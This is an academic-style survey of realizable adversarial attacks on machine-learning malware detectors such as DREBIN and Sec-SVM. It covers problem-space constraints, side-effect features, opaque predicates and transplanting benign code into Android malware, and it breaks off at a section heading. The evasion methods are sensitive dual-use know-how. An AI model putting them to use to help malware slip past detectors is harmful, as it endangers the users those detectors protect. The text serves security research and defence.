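# Realizable adversarial attacks on machine learning in software security, and the role of program analysis

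## How software classifiers read programs and how they are evaded

Machine learning now helps determine whether a program is malicious. A researcher or an antivirus company trains a statistical model on programs that analysts have labelled malicious or benign, then uses the model to label programs that nobody has examined. The older method compares each file with a database of signatures, which are byte patterns taken from known malware. Park and Yener (2020) point out in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* that signatures stop only known attacks. A learned model is appealing because it can generalise to new ones.

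The model also has a weakness, because malware writers can keep changing their program until the model labels it benign. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change of this kind. Against a malware detector, it matters only if it produces a real program that installs and runs, still does what its author wants, passes the other checks it will meet, and gets the wrong label from the model. Researchers call such an attack *realizable*. Many published attacks fall short of this. Park and Yener complain that these attacks produce only a list of numbers describing what an evasive file should look like, not the file itself. Attackers try to produce a working file using program analysis, a set of techniques for examining and rewriting software automatically. Defenders use the same techniques against them.

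### From a program to a verdict

A detector usually uses an extractor to turn the program into a list of numbers, the feature vector, which a model then scores. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) write $z$ for an object in the problem space (the apps, executables or documents that a detector might receive) and $x$ for a vector in the feature space. A function called the feature mapping, $\varphi$, links them, with $\varphi(z) = x$. The model scores how well $x$ fits each class and outputs the class with the highest score. With two classes, malicious and benign, this is equivalent to comparing a single score with a threshold.

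*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that designers often set a high threshold for labeling a file malicious, because most files are benign and false alarms accumulate quickly. The higher the threshold, the less an attacker has to lower a malicious file's score to evade detection.

Designers differ widely in what they put into the vector. Some classifiers count short sequences of bytes or instructions. MalConv, a neural network, takes the raw bytes of a file and learns its own features from them. SL2013, a detector of malicious PDFs, records which of 6,087 "structural paths" a document contains. Each path is the shortest chain of references from the document's root to one of its objects. Extraction usually discards information, so many different programs share one vector. There are also many vectors that no program produces.

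### Why a program is harder to alter than a picture

In the keynote talk *Trustworthy AI… for Systems Security*, Cavallaro (2023) showed the standard example of an adversarial attack. A model labels a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after someone adds noise too faint to notice. The noise is easy to compute because the gradient of the model's error gives the direction in which to change each pixel slightly to push the label toward the wrong class. Any pixel values from 0 to 255 still make a picture, so the attacker can apply all the changes at once. Cavallaro then replaced the panda with an Android app and the noise with a question mark.

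Although a byte also ranges from 0 to 255, changing one in the code portion of an executable may produce an invalid instruction or pass a function the wrong argument, as Park and Yener explain. On Android, a verifier also tests the correctness of an app's bytecode (the compiled instructions that Android runs) as each class loads, according to *DroidBreaker* (2026). Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) note in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* that Android closes an app if a single value of the wrong type reaches a system function.

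Even when a modification doesn't cause a crash, changing one feature can change others. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Conservation in Adversarial Classifier Evasion*, give an example with two features of a PDF, the number of JavaScript objects and the file size. Suppose the model treats few JavaScript objects and a large file as signs of a benign document. An attacker who could change the features independently would lower the first and raise the second. But deleting JavaScript objects from a real PDF also makes the file smaller, which moves the second feature in the wrong direction.

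Finding a working program that produces a desired feature vector is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. For software, the feature mapping is typically neither invertible nor differentiable, so an attacker can't compute the program directly from the vector or follow a gradient through the mapping to find which instruction to edit.

### Some vocabulary from program analysis

A toy program is enough to show most of the terms.

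```
1  n = read_number()
2  total = 0
3  if n > 10:
4      total = n * 2
5  print("finished")
6  print(total)
```

**Static analysis** examines the program without running it. A tool can list the string "finished" and work out from the text alone that the last line prints either 0 or twice the input.

**Dynamic analysis** runs the program and records what happens. If the input is 4, the record contains two lines of output but not line 4, which did not execute. Malware is run in a sandbox, an isolated machine that logs system calls, file changes and network traffic. The record covers only what the program did during that run, and monitoring takes too much computing power for a phone. Static analysis takes little computing power and covers code that a given run would skip, but it misses code that the program downloads or decrypts later.

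A **control-flow graph** has a node for each stretch of instructions and an arrow for each possible next step. In the toy program, arrows lead from line 3 to line 4 and to line 5, because the condition can be true or false.

A **call graph** does the same for functions. Here the main program has one arrow to `read_number` and one to `print`.

A **program slice** is the set of statements that affect, or are affected by, a chosen point. Slicing backwards from line 6 gives lines 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, but not line 5, which does not affect `total`. An attacker who wants to copy a working piece of one program into another needs a slice, because the piece will fail without the statements it depends on.

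**Dead-code removal** deletes instructions that can never run. If someone adds a function that contains a web address but is never called, a crude extractor still records the address, while a tool that follows the call graph discards the function.

**Obfuscation** rewrites a program so that it is hard to read but behaves as before. The toy program could store "finished" in scrambled form and unscramble it just before printing. Honest developers also obfuscate their code to protect it from copying, so obfuscation alone is weak evidence that a program is malicious.

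An **opaque predicate** is a condition whose value is known to its author but hard to determine by static analysis. For example, the condition "n² + n is even" is always true, because n² + n is the product of two consecutive whole numbers, but a tool that does not work out the arithmetic has to assume that both branches are possible. Dead-code removal then misses the code in the branch that never runs.

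### DREBIN and Sec-SVM

Many later experiments target DREBIN, an Android malware detector. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, designed it to run on the phone itself, so they used only static analysis. DREBIN extracts eight sets of text strings from each app. Four come from the manifest, the file in which every Android app declares its parts and needs. These cover hardware components, requested permissions, the names of the app's components, and the system messages that the app listens for. The other four come from the disassembled code and cover calls to restricted system functions, the permissions that the app actually uses, calls that malware often makes, and network addresses.

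Each distinct string is one feature, and the evaluation had roughly 545,000 of them. An app's vector has a 1 for each string the app contains and a 0 for every other string. For example, an app that sends premium-rate text messages has a 1 for the `SEND_SMS` permission, probably another for the telephony hardware, and zeros almost everywhere else.

The model is a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that separates malicious from benign vectors by the widest margin. Training gives every feature $s$ a weight $w_s$, and the score of an app is the sum of the weights of the features it contains:

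$$f(x) = \sum_{s \in x} w_s$$

If the sum exceeds a threshold, DREBIN labels the app malicious. The phone only has to add the numbers, and the largest ones show the user why the app was flagged. On 123,453 applications and 5,560 malware samples, DREBIN detected 94% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. Arp and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a static method cannot rule out obfuscated malware or malware that loads its code while running.

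A plain sum is also easy to attack. Someone who knows the weights can rank them, then add absent features that lower the score and remove present ones that raise it. When Demontis and colleagues simulated this attacker, changing two features cut DREBIN's detection rate to 60% at a 1% false-positive rate.

Their remedy, Sec-SVM, keeps the linear model and limits the weights. When an attacker changes $K$ binary features, the score can fall, per change, by no more than the average of the $K$ largest weights in absolute value, and so never by more than the single largest. Sec-SVM therefore trains under a constraint that holds each weight between a lower and an upper bound:

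$$w_k^{\mathrm{lb}} \le w_k \le w_k^{\mathrm{ub}}$$

The model then has to spread its evidence over many features. In the experiments, the largest weight averaged about 2.5 for the ordinary machine and 0.5 for Sec-SVM, so an attacker needs at least five changes to match what one change could do before. The simulated attack had to alter fifteen features to bring Sec-SVM's detection rate down to the same 60%, compared with two for the ordinary machine. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, although fifteen is only 7.5 times two. Sec-SVM's detection rate was slightly lower than the ordinary machine's when there was no attack.

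These figures come from flipping entries in vectors, and no altered apps were built. The simulation did respect some facts about apps. For example, it never removed a manifest feature, since removing a permission would limit what the app can do. But the defence relies on the claim that an attacker who must change many features of a real app will probably break something. There are good reasons to believe this. Adding an unused permission is harmless, but hiding a call to a system function means encrypting the method or class that makes the call, which can introduce new suspicious calls or stop the app from working. However, the number of changed features may be a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that a cap on the total change to the vector matters less when the attacker edits real programs, because one inserted piece of code can switch on many features at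 once.

After enough changes, the simulated malware had nearly the same feature statistics as benign apps, so no choice of weights or learning algorithm could separate the two well. Demontis and colleagues attribute this limit to the choice of features.

### Evasion, and what the attacker knows

These are all evasion attacks, which change an input after the model is trained so that the model misclassifies it. Poisoning attacks instead corrupt the training data so that the model learns the wrong patterns. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats them as a separate class in its taxonomy.

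The difficulty of evasion depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the full model, including its weights, and usually its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. "Grey box" covers everything in between, so Park and Yener ask for a careful definition each time. The papers they reviewed differ in what they assume the attacker knows, and some assume access to the malware's source code.

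Demontis and colleagues distinguish levels of attacker knowledge by whether the attacker has the training data, the feature set and the trained model. An attacker with perfect knowledge has all three. They think this is unlikely in practice and use it to estimate the most damage an attack could do. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the features and the learning algorithm, gathers other apps, and trains a substitute model to practise on. A mimicry attacker knows only the features and changes the malware to look more like benign apps. An attacker who knows nothing about the detector runs a commercial obfuscator over the malware. They tested this last attack on real obfuscated apps, and detection never fell below 90% at the usual false-positive rate.

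Black-box attackers also differ in what they learn from the detector. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* separates attacks on detectors that return a score from attacks on detectors that return only a verdict. A score shows the attacker whether each edit helped. An attacker who sees only verdicts can't distinguish an edit that takes the malware most of the way to the threshold from one that has no effect.

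The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of originally detected samples that evade detection after modification. If a detector catches 90 of 100 malicious apps and 45 of those 90 evade it once modified, the rate is 50%. The rate also depends on the detection threshold. It can be calculated without running the modified apps or even building them, so a study that only edits feature vectors can report a success rate in the same form as one that builds and tests every app.

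### From vectors to files

Early theory modelled evasion as changes to a feature vector. According to Tong and colleagues, Dalvi and others built one of the first such models, and Lowd and Meek then formalised the problem as finding the smallest change to the features that makes the classifier label a sample benign. Vectors were simpler to reason about, and most work on defences used them too. A few early researchers altered real objects instead, such as Fogla and others, who disguised network attacks as normal traffic to get past intrusion detectors.

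Gradients made the vector approach much more powerful. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, used them to evade several common kinds of classifier and tried the method on PDF malware detection. Šrndić and Laskov then made such changes in actual PDF files, mainly by adding content. As *PAD* (2023) explains, the features extracted from the finished file do not quite match the vector the attacker aimed for, yet the files still evaded scanners. EvadeML, by Xu and others, needs no target vector because it mutates the PDF directly, gets a score from the detector, and uses a sandbox to check that the malicious behaviour survives. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, divides them into those that optimise against a model and those that follow rules of thumb,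 such as imitating the structure of benign files.

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2019) calls attacks "realizable" when an attacker can carry them out in actual malware. It examines whether training a detector against simulated attacks on feature vectors protects it from realizable ones. The abstract of the 2017 draft had contrasted attacks in "problem space" with attacks in "feature space". Also in 2019, Pierazzi and colleagues set out the formal constraints on realizable attacks. They counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning over six years, of which roughly 40 dealt with malware, and many of those considered only feature-space attacks.

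Vector attacks continued after that, but their assumptions became more explicit. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020) formally assumes that the inverse mapping can be solved, and grants that otherwise the adversarial example exists only in theory. *PAD* defends working with vectors by citing preliminary tests with a refined version of DREBIN's features, in which the unintended changes that come with a real edit did not weaken the attacks much. *REPLICANT* (2026) instead starts from edits to real code whose effect on the features is known. Even when an attack produces a real file, the program's behavior may have changed. According to *DroidBreaker*, none of the earlier Android attacks it reviewed had a test that could reliably show that the altered apps still behaved like the originals.

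## What makes an attack realizable: definitions and theorems

At first, researchers who altered real programs each chose their own rules for a valid result. Some ran the modified files in a sandbox, some surveyed developers, and others relied on the design of their edits to keep the programs valid. Pierazzi and colleagues noted that these studies had much in common, but that it was unclear how to compare the attacks. They proposed a general definition of a problem-space attack and proved two theorems about when such an attack exists.

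### The attack on the vector

The definition builds on the simpler attack on vectors. Take a malicious program $z$ with feature vector $x$. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the vector that makes the model choose a target class $t$, here "benign":

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta \models \Omega} f_t(x + \delta)$$

The function $f_t$ decreases as the model favours class $t$ more strongly, and it is negative when the model outputs $t$. For a detector with two classes, $f_t$ can be the malware score minus the threshold. The symbol $\Omega$ stands for the feature-space constraints, and $\delta \models \Omega$ means the change satisfies them. With DREBIN, for example, every entry must stay 0 or 1, and an attacker who only adds code must also keep every existing 1. The attack succeeds if $f_t(x + \delta^*) < 0$.

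Against a linear model like DREBIN's, finding $\delta^*$ takes little more than sorting the weights. The attacker must still produce an app that has the modified feature vector.

### The inverse feature-mapping problem

The attacker needs a program $z'$ with $\varphi(z') = x + \delta^*$, but for software the feature mapping $\varphi$ usually has no inverse. DREBIN records only whether a string occurs in an app, so an app that sends one text message and an app that sends a hundred may have the same vector. DREBIN also infers which permissions an app uses from the restricted calls in its code, so no app has a vector that contains a used permission without a call that needs it. Quiring (2021) observes that most other areas of application also lack a one-to-one relation between the problem space and the feature space.

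The lack of an inverse would matter less if $\varphi$ were differentiable. Nobody can turn an image classifier's internal features back into a unique picture either, but an attacker can follow the gradient through the network to the pixels and change those directly. Pierazzi and colleagues class the mappings for images and audio as differentiable but not invertible. In the attacks they reviewed on source code, PDFs, Windows executables and Android apps, the mapping was neither. A gradient gives the effect of a very small change, but programs change in discrete steps, such as adding or removing a function call.

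### Four constraints on the modified program

A program with the right vector also has to work and pass other checks, so Pierazzi and colleagues define four constraints.

The **available transformations**, $\mathcal{T}$, are the edits the attacker can make. Each edit turns one object in the problem space into another, and an attack applies a sequence of edits, $\mathbf{T}$. An attacker who has the source code can replace a `for` loop with a `while` loop, but one who has only a compiled Windows file may be limited to appending bytes to the end. An attacker may also choose to avoid some edits, for example by only adding code, since deleting code could remove the malicious function.

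**Preserved semantics** means that the program still does what the attacker needs. The formal condition uses a set of automated tests, $\Upsilon$:

$$[\![z]\!]^{\tau} = [\![\mathbf{T}(z)]\!]^{\tau} \quad \text{for every test } \tau \in \Upsilon$$

The double brackets denote the test's outcome, which must be the same before and after the edits. For a malicious PDF, a test might open the file in a sandbox and check that its malicious network activity still occurs. The choice of tests determines how much behaviour the edits must preserve. A criminal who hides spyware in a game needs the game to work too, or victims will delete it, but the sender of a malicious PDF may not care whether the page displays correctly.

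**Plausibility** means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. The condition is $\pi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = 1$ for every manual test $\pi \in \Pi$. Quiring, Maier and Rieck, who attacked models that identify the author of source code, surveyed developers to check whether the altered code seemed to be written by a human. An Android app can run correctly and still fail such a test if, for example, a torch app contains a bank's payment screen.

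**Robustness to preprocessing** covers the automatic steps that a defender may apply before classification. For a set of such steps, $\Lambda$, the condition is

$$\mathbf{A}(\mathbf{T}(z)) = \mathbf{T}(z) \quad \text{for every step } \mathbf{A} \in \Lambda$$

The cleaning step must leave the modified program as it is. Dead-code removal, for instance, would delete an added function that nothing calls. Grosse and others evaded an Android detector by adding single lines to the manifest. Pierazzi and colleagues object that a defender could easily detect and remove these lines, because the app never uses the added permissions and the added class names refer to no code. They also advise attackers against relying on such fragile features, which developers tend to remove first when improving a model.

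Taken literally, the preprocessing equation is sometimes stricter than the attacker needs. If the original malware already contained dead code, the cleaning step would change the file and the equation would fail, even though the model might still label the cleaned file benign. In other cases the equation is too lenient, because it still holds when a scanner stops the attack by raising an alarm without changing the file. For example, Rosenberg and others attacked Windows detectors by inserting system calls that do nothing useful, such as reading zero bytes from a file. To insert them, they patched the import address table, which a program uses to find system functions. Malware authors are known to patch this table, so Pierazzi and colleagues expect ordinary program analysis to flag the result as suspicious.

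*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, replaces robustness to preprocessing with "absent artifacts". An artifact is a trace that the modification leaves in the program. The new name fits the patched import table better than the old one, since a trace can expose an attack whether a tool deletes the trace or only detects it.

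The four constraints together form the problem-space constraints, $\Gamma$. A sequence of edits is valid if it satisfies all of them, written $\mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma$. The problem-space constraints determine the feature-space constraints, $\Omega$, but some have no counterpart in $\Omega$. For example, an attacker may want the modified app to be about as large as a typical benign one, but no constraint on the feature vector can express this if the vector doesn't include size.

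### Side-effect features

Suppose the attacker wants to switch on one feature that represents a call to some system function. The call needs valid arguments, which may require objects whose classes the app doesn't contain. If an added class shares a name with an existing one, the editing tool has to rename it. The feature extractor may record any of these extra changes.

Pierazzi and colleagues call these additional feature changes side-effect features and collect them in a vector $\eta$, so that the modified program has the features $x + \delta^* + \eta$. In the PDF example from the previous section, the side effect of deleting the JavaScript is a smaller file. Side effects don't necessarily follow the gradient, so they can raise or lower the score. They also depend on the program that receives the code. Inserting the same code into two apps has different side effects if only one of them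 already contains a class that the code requires.

The full definition of a problem-space attack is then

$$\arg\min_{\mathbf{T} \in \mathcal{T}} f_t(\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))) = f_t(x + \delta^* + \eta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma$$

Pierazzi and colleagues compare $\eta$ to a projection in numerical optimisation. When a solver steps outside the permitted region, it moves back to a nearby permitted point. Similarly, the attacker's ideal vector lies outside the set of vectors that valid programs can produce, and $\eta$ shifts it back into that set. Unlike the solver, though, the attacker has no formula for the permitted region, which here is defined by the set of valid programs. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that computing the exact effect of $\eta$ in advance is generally infeasible, although *DroidBreaker* claims this is feasible for Android apps.

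### A worked example

Suppose a linear detector labels an app malicious if its score is above 0. The score starts from a bias of −0.2, and four features matter:

- permission to send text messages, weight +1.0, already present in the malware
- a call to an API (a system function) common in benign apps, weight −0.9
- a class that this API requires, weight +0.4
- a screen common in benign apps, weight −0.7

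The malware starts with a score of −0.2 + 1.0 = 0.8. The attacker can only add features, and the API call doesn't work without its class.

| Added to the malware | Score | Label | Working app? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.8 | malicious | yes |
| API | −0.1 | benign | no |
| API and class | 0.3 | malicious | yes |
| screen | 0.1 | malicious | yes |
| API and screen | −0.8 | benign | no |
| API, class and screen | −0.4 | benign | yes |

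An attacker who works only with vectors would stop after adding the API, because −0.1 is already below the threshold. In a real app, adding the API also adds the class as a side effect, which raises the score to 0.3. Adding the screen as well lowers the score to −0.4, and the attack succeeds.

If side effects are ignored, the best score is −0.8, from the API and the screen without the class. The best score for a working app is −0.4. Pierazzi and colleagues point out more generally that when an attacker pushes the score as far as possible, the real program can at best match the score calculated without side effects. When an attack barely crosses the threshold, side effects can help or hurt the attacker. If the class had a weight of −0.4 instead of +0.4, adding the API would have taken the score to −0.5 rather than the −0.1 that the attacker expected. An attacker who can't predict the side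 effects therefore has reason to aim well past the threshold.

### When a real attack exists

The first theorem gives a necessary condition. A problem-space attack on a program exists only if a feature-space attack exists under the constraints $\Omega$.

To see why, suppose that a valid sequence of edits $\mathbf{T}$ fools the model. The edits change the vector by $\delta^\dagger = \varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) - x$. Since the edits satisfy $\Gamma$, and $\Gamma$ is at least as strict as $\Omega$, $\delta^\dagger$ satisfies $\Omega$. The model gives $x + \delta^\dagger$ the wrong label, so $\delta^\dagger$ is a successful feature-space attack. In the example, the last row of the table is a working app, and its vector also evades the detector in feature space.

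An attacker can use the theorem as a quick check before building anything. The theorem is more useful to a defender, because a proof that no permitted vector evades the model also rules out evasion by any real program, provided $\Omega$ allows every change that a valid edit could cause. Grosse and others limited their attack to 20 changed features. If they had proved that no attack succeeds within this limit, a real attacker could still have succeeded by changing 21. Failing to find an attack is weaker evidence than even such a limited proof, since the search may have missed one.

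The second theorem gives a sufficient condition. Suppose a feature-space attack exists and, in addition, the attacker can realize every permitted change:

$$\forall \delta \models \Omega, \quad \exists \mathbf{T}: \quad \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma \ \text{ and } \ \varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta$$

Then a problem-space attack also exists, because the attacker can find $\delta^*$ in feature space and apply the edits that produce exactly this change. Pierazzi and colleagues construct these edits one feature at a time, assuming that the attacker knows, for every feature, an edit that can set it to any value without changing the others.

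This is nearly true for images, where an attacker can change any pixel without affecting its neighbours. It is rarely true for software, because features depend on one another. In the example, an attacker cannot add the API without also adding its class.

A small change to the example shows why the necessary condition isn't enough. If the benign screen has a weight of −0.2 instead of −0.7, adding the API and the screen without the class gives a score of −0.3, so a feature-space attack exists. But the detector catches all four working apps, which score 0.8 with nothing added, 0.6 with the screen, 0.3 with the API and its class, and 0.1 with all three.

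The sufficient condition is also stronger than an attack needs. In the original example, the attacker can't realize every permitted vector, but the attack can still succeed because one evasive vector belongs to a working app. Pierazzi and colleagues require more because the attacker may not know which edits lead to a particular vector. Many attacks on software meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one. An evasive vector exists, but the attacker can't produce arbitrary vectors, so only a search will show whether a working program evades the model.

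A corollary covers the case where an attacker can set only some features freely. The attacker can then restrict the search to those features, where each change in value corresponds to a real edit to the program. The bytes at the end of a Windows executable are almost free in this sense when the model reads raw bytes, as MalConv does. Pierazzi and colleagues report no side effects for an attack of this kind by Kolosnjaji and others, but note that it wouldn't survive preprocessing that removes redundant bytes. The program doesn't use these bytes, so they are easy to change or remove.

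### What "preserved" can mean

The definition of preserved semantics relies on tests because program equivalence is undecidable. No algorithm can correctly determine whether two programs behave the same for every pair of programs.

Deciding whether two programs are equivalent is at least as hard as the halting problem. For any program $P$, we can write a program $Q$ that runs $P$ with its output hidden and then prints "done". $Q$ behaves the same as a program that loops forever and prints nothing exactly when $P$ never finishes. An algorithm that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

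In practice, "preserved" means "passes these tests", so the strength of the claim depends on the tests. The toy program from the previous section doubles its input if the input is above 10. Suppose a faulty edit makes it triple the input instead. A test with input 20 reveals the fault because the program returns 60 instead of 40, but a test with input 4 misses it because the changed line never runs. Malware often contains code that runs only on a certain date or after a command from its operator, and a short sandbox run can miss damage to this code in the same way.

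We can prove that a particular edit is safe even though the general problem is undecidable. A compiler writer can show that a certain way of replacing `for` loops with `while` loops preserves behaviour, and an attacker can reason in the same way about code placed behind a condition that is always false. Researchers say that an attack using only such edits preserves semantics *by construction*. The argument holds if the tool makes the edit correctly and the program doesn't react to being edited. Some apps compute a checksum of their own file and quit if it has changed, so adding code that never runs would break them.

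Tests and proofs by construction therefore fail in different ways, so a convincing study would use both. A proof covers all inputs but gives little assurance if the editing tool has bugs. Tests can catch such bugs, but they cover only the behaviour that they trigger.

### Who judges plausibility

Plausibility is harder to test than behaviour because it depends on who is looking. An app can look normal to a phone user, who sees its screens and permission requests, but suspicious to a malware analyst, who may read the bytecode and notice a condition that makes no sense.

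A human judge also limits the scale of an attack, because someone who generates thousands of malware variants can't ask a panel of developers to inspect each one. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (Demetrio, Biggio and Roli, 2022) requires a practical attack to be automatable, meaning that it can run repeatedly without much human work.

Researchers rely on proxies for plausibility. In the attacks that Pierazzi and colleagues compared, the evidence ranged from surveys of people to checks that a PDF still opened in a reader, and they found no explicit evidence for the appended Windows bytes. Opening correctly shows that a file is valid, which is a much lower standard than looking genuine. Another approach is to insert only code from real benign apps, on the grounds that real code looks real. This argument is reasonable for each inserted piece but weaker for the whole app, since code that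 is ordinary in its original app can be out of place in another.

### Searching for the edits

Neither theorem gives a measure of how much work it takes to find an attack. If an attacker can insert or leave out each of 30 pieces of code, there are more than a billion combinations, and building and testing them all is impractical.

Pieces can share side effects, so how much a piece changes the score can depend on which pieces the attacker has already inserted. This makes the choice harder than picking every piece that lowers the score on its own. Suppose the worked example had a second benign API, with a weight of −0.3, that requires the same class as the first. Inserted alone, it raises the score by 0.1 because the class adds 0.4, so an attacker who evaluated each piece separately would reject it. But if the first API is already inserted, the class is already there, and adding the second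 API lowers the score by 0.3.

Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish two main ways to search. A gradient-driven search starts with the feature vector. The attacker uses the model's gradient to find the features that would lower the score most, then uses an approximate inverse of the feature mapping to choose edits that should produce them. Pierazzi and colleagues' own Android attack, which transplants code from benign apps into malware, works this way. Calculating with vectors takes very little time, so the attacker can compare many options before building a file. But because the inverse is approximate, the edits may have side effects that make the planned attack fail.

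A problem-driven search starts with the program. The attacker makes random edits, checks how the detector responds, and builds on the versions that did best. Xu and others used genetic programming to do this with PDFs, while Quiring, Maier and Rieck used a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores sequences of edits and concentrates on the promising ones. The attacker needs no inverse mapping, and each score includes the side effects of the edits because the detector scores a real file. The drawback is that the attacker has to build and test many files.

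Demetrio and colleagues write the whole attack as a search over edits:

$$\max_{\delta} L(h(x; \delta), y; \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\delta) \le \varepsilon$$

The symbols have different meanings here. $x$ is the program, and $\delta$ holds the settings of an edit. If the input were a picture and the edit a rotation, $\delta$ could be just the angle. The function $h$ applies the edit, and $L$ measures the error that a model with parameters $\theta$ makes on the true label $y$. The function $g$ measures the size of the modification, for example by counting the bytes that the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on that size.

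The new formula replaces the usual sum $x + \delta$, which can't express edits to a program's structure. It needs no term for side effects, because $h$ produces the modified program and the model scores that program directly. But $h$ has to preserve the program's function by design, and the formula has no separate conditions for plausibility or preprocessing, so an attacker who cares about these has to build them into $h$ or $g$. The formula is therefore convenient for running attacks, while the four constraints are more useful for checking what an attack has left out.

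Gradients can also help with this kind of search if the attacker has the model and it is differentiable. A small inverse-mapping problem remains even when the model reads raw bytes, because the model first converts each byte into a list of numbers, and the gradient may point to a list that matches no byte. Demetrio and colleagues describe an attack that tries to replace each selected byte with one that is nearby in this numerical space and lowers the malware score, then repeats the process.

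An attacker without access to the model has to learn from queries, and the number needed varies widely with the method. Anderson and others trained an agent to choose edits by rewarding it whenever a file evaded detection. According to Demetrio and colleagues, this took thousands of queries, and the attacker also had to check files in a sandbox at every iteration because some edits could break the program. Their own genetic algorithm needed fewer queries because it inserted content from benign files instead of optimising every byte. It also didn't need a sandbox, because its edits were designed not to break the program.

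An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with gradients, and submit the resulting files to the real detector. This needs few queries to the real detector during the attack, but it works only if the substitute is differentiable and resembles the target closely enough. Pierazzi and colleagues also describe hybrid searches, which rely heavily on both gradients and trial edits. For example, Rosenberg and others used a substitute's gradients to choose which system calls to add, then inserted those calls into the real program.

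## Experiments that rewrite malicious programs

In 2017, Yang and others tried to evade DREBIN (2014) by moving code from one part of a malicious app to another. Most of the modified apps broke. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, failures appeared after ten or more modifications on average, while evading Sec-SVM (2017) requires changing more than 50 features. Later attackers therefore needed to make many changes to a program without breaking it. Their methods range from inserting whole pieces of benign software to rerouting single function calls.

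### Transplanting benign code into Android malware

Pierazzi and colleagues use software transplantation. Their tool cuts a working piece out of a benign app, the donor, and inserts it into a malicious one, the host. To give the host the feature for a screen that is common in benign apps, the tool finds a statement in a donor that opens this screen. A forward slice from that statement collects the screen's code and every function it calls. A backward slice collects the statements that prepare the arguments. The tool leaves out Android's own classes because the host can already use them.

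The attack only adds code, and the tool keeps this code from interfering with the host app by putting it behind an opaque predicate that is false whenever the app runs. The app fills a list with random true and false values and checks it against a long series of random conditions, each of which requires at least one of three entries to have a specified value. A random list meets one such condition with probability 7/8, so it meets 100 of them with probability $(7/8)^{100}$, or about 1 in 630,000. The tool's predicates have more than 100 conditions, and no predicate was true in 100 million trials. Deciding whether *any* list could meet all the conditions is the 3-SAT problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. A static analyser is therefore unlikely to be able to show that the added code never runs.

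Pierazzi and colleagues say that this preserves the malware's behaviour by construction. Their argument is strictly probabilistic, but the probability of failure is negligible. They also checked that the optimiser in Soot, a program-analysis framework, did not remove the added code, though this covers only one kind of preprocessing. A defender could instead look for the predicates, the only artificial code in the app, so the tool varies their form to avoid a recognisable pattern.

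Some benign features are unsafe to copy even when their code never runs. For example, an app can declare in its manifest that it opens PDF files. If this declaration were copied into the malware, the phone would offer the malware as a PDF reader, and a user who chose it would start the transplanted screen. The attack leaves such declarations out.

The search uses code pieces that the tool prepares in advance. For each of the 500 features that DREBIN weights most strongly as benign, the tool extracts pieces from five donor apps. It then inserts each piece into a nearly empty app to see which features the piece adds, including side effects. If those features add up to a malicious score, the tool discards the piece.

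For each malware sample, the tool ignores the features that the host already has and ranks the pieces by how much their remaining features lower the score. It adds pieces to the feature vector in this order until the model would label the app benign. In the previous section's example, the benign screen lowers the score by 0.7, while the API and its class together lower it by 0.5. The tool would add the screen first, which takes the score from 0.8 to 0.1, and then the API with its class, which takes it to −0.4. The tool builds the app and classifies the real file only after this calculation. It also rejects pieces that would add more than one permission, or any permission that Android lists as dangerous, because early versions of the attack tended to add suspiciously many permissions.

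### What the 100% success rate counts

Pierazzi and colleagues used about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious. They trained the detectors on a random two thirds of the apps and tested them on the rest, which included 5,952 malicious apps. DREBIN detected 5,330 of these and Sec-SVM detected 4,108. The attack started from these detected apps.

Whenever the tool transplanted code into an app without an error, the app evaded its detector. This held for both detectors, whether the attack stopped just past the threshold or continued until the app scored like a typical benign one. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than 2,000 seconds.

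This 100% success rate excludes the apps on which the transplantation software failed. Against DREBIN, 89.5% of transplantations ran without errors when the attacker aimed just past the threshold, and 85% did when the attacker aimed further past it. Against Sec-SVM, the figures were 80.4% and 73.3%. If we count the errors as failed attacks, these percentages are the success rates.

Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the errors to bugs in FlowDroid, the research tool they used for the transplantation, rather than to a flaw in the attack. For example, FlowDroid couldn't write large apps built for older versions of Android. A better tool might well handle these cases. But errors were most common against Sec-SVM in the high-confidence setting, where the attack has to insert the most code. Excluding the errors therefore removes more attempts in the settings that are hardest for the attacker, which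 makes the two detectors look equally easy to evade.

The 100% figure is also weak evidence that the apps still work. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started the modified apps on an emulator, which they describe as a smoke test. A later attack paper, *DroidBreaker*, reports that transplantation methods often fail to rebuild the app.

The attack is easier in this experiment because the attacker knows the whole model, but harder because the random split gives the detector training data from the same period as the malware. In practice, a detector has to label apps newer than those it learned from.

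Despite these limits, the comparison with Sec-SVM supports the earlier argument that the number of changed features is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, as its designers intended. But the modified apps differed little in size and other general statistics from those that evaded DREBIN, and most stayed within the range of benign apps.

### Mutating documents

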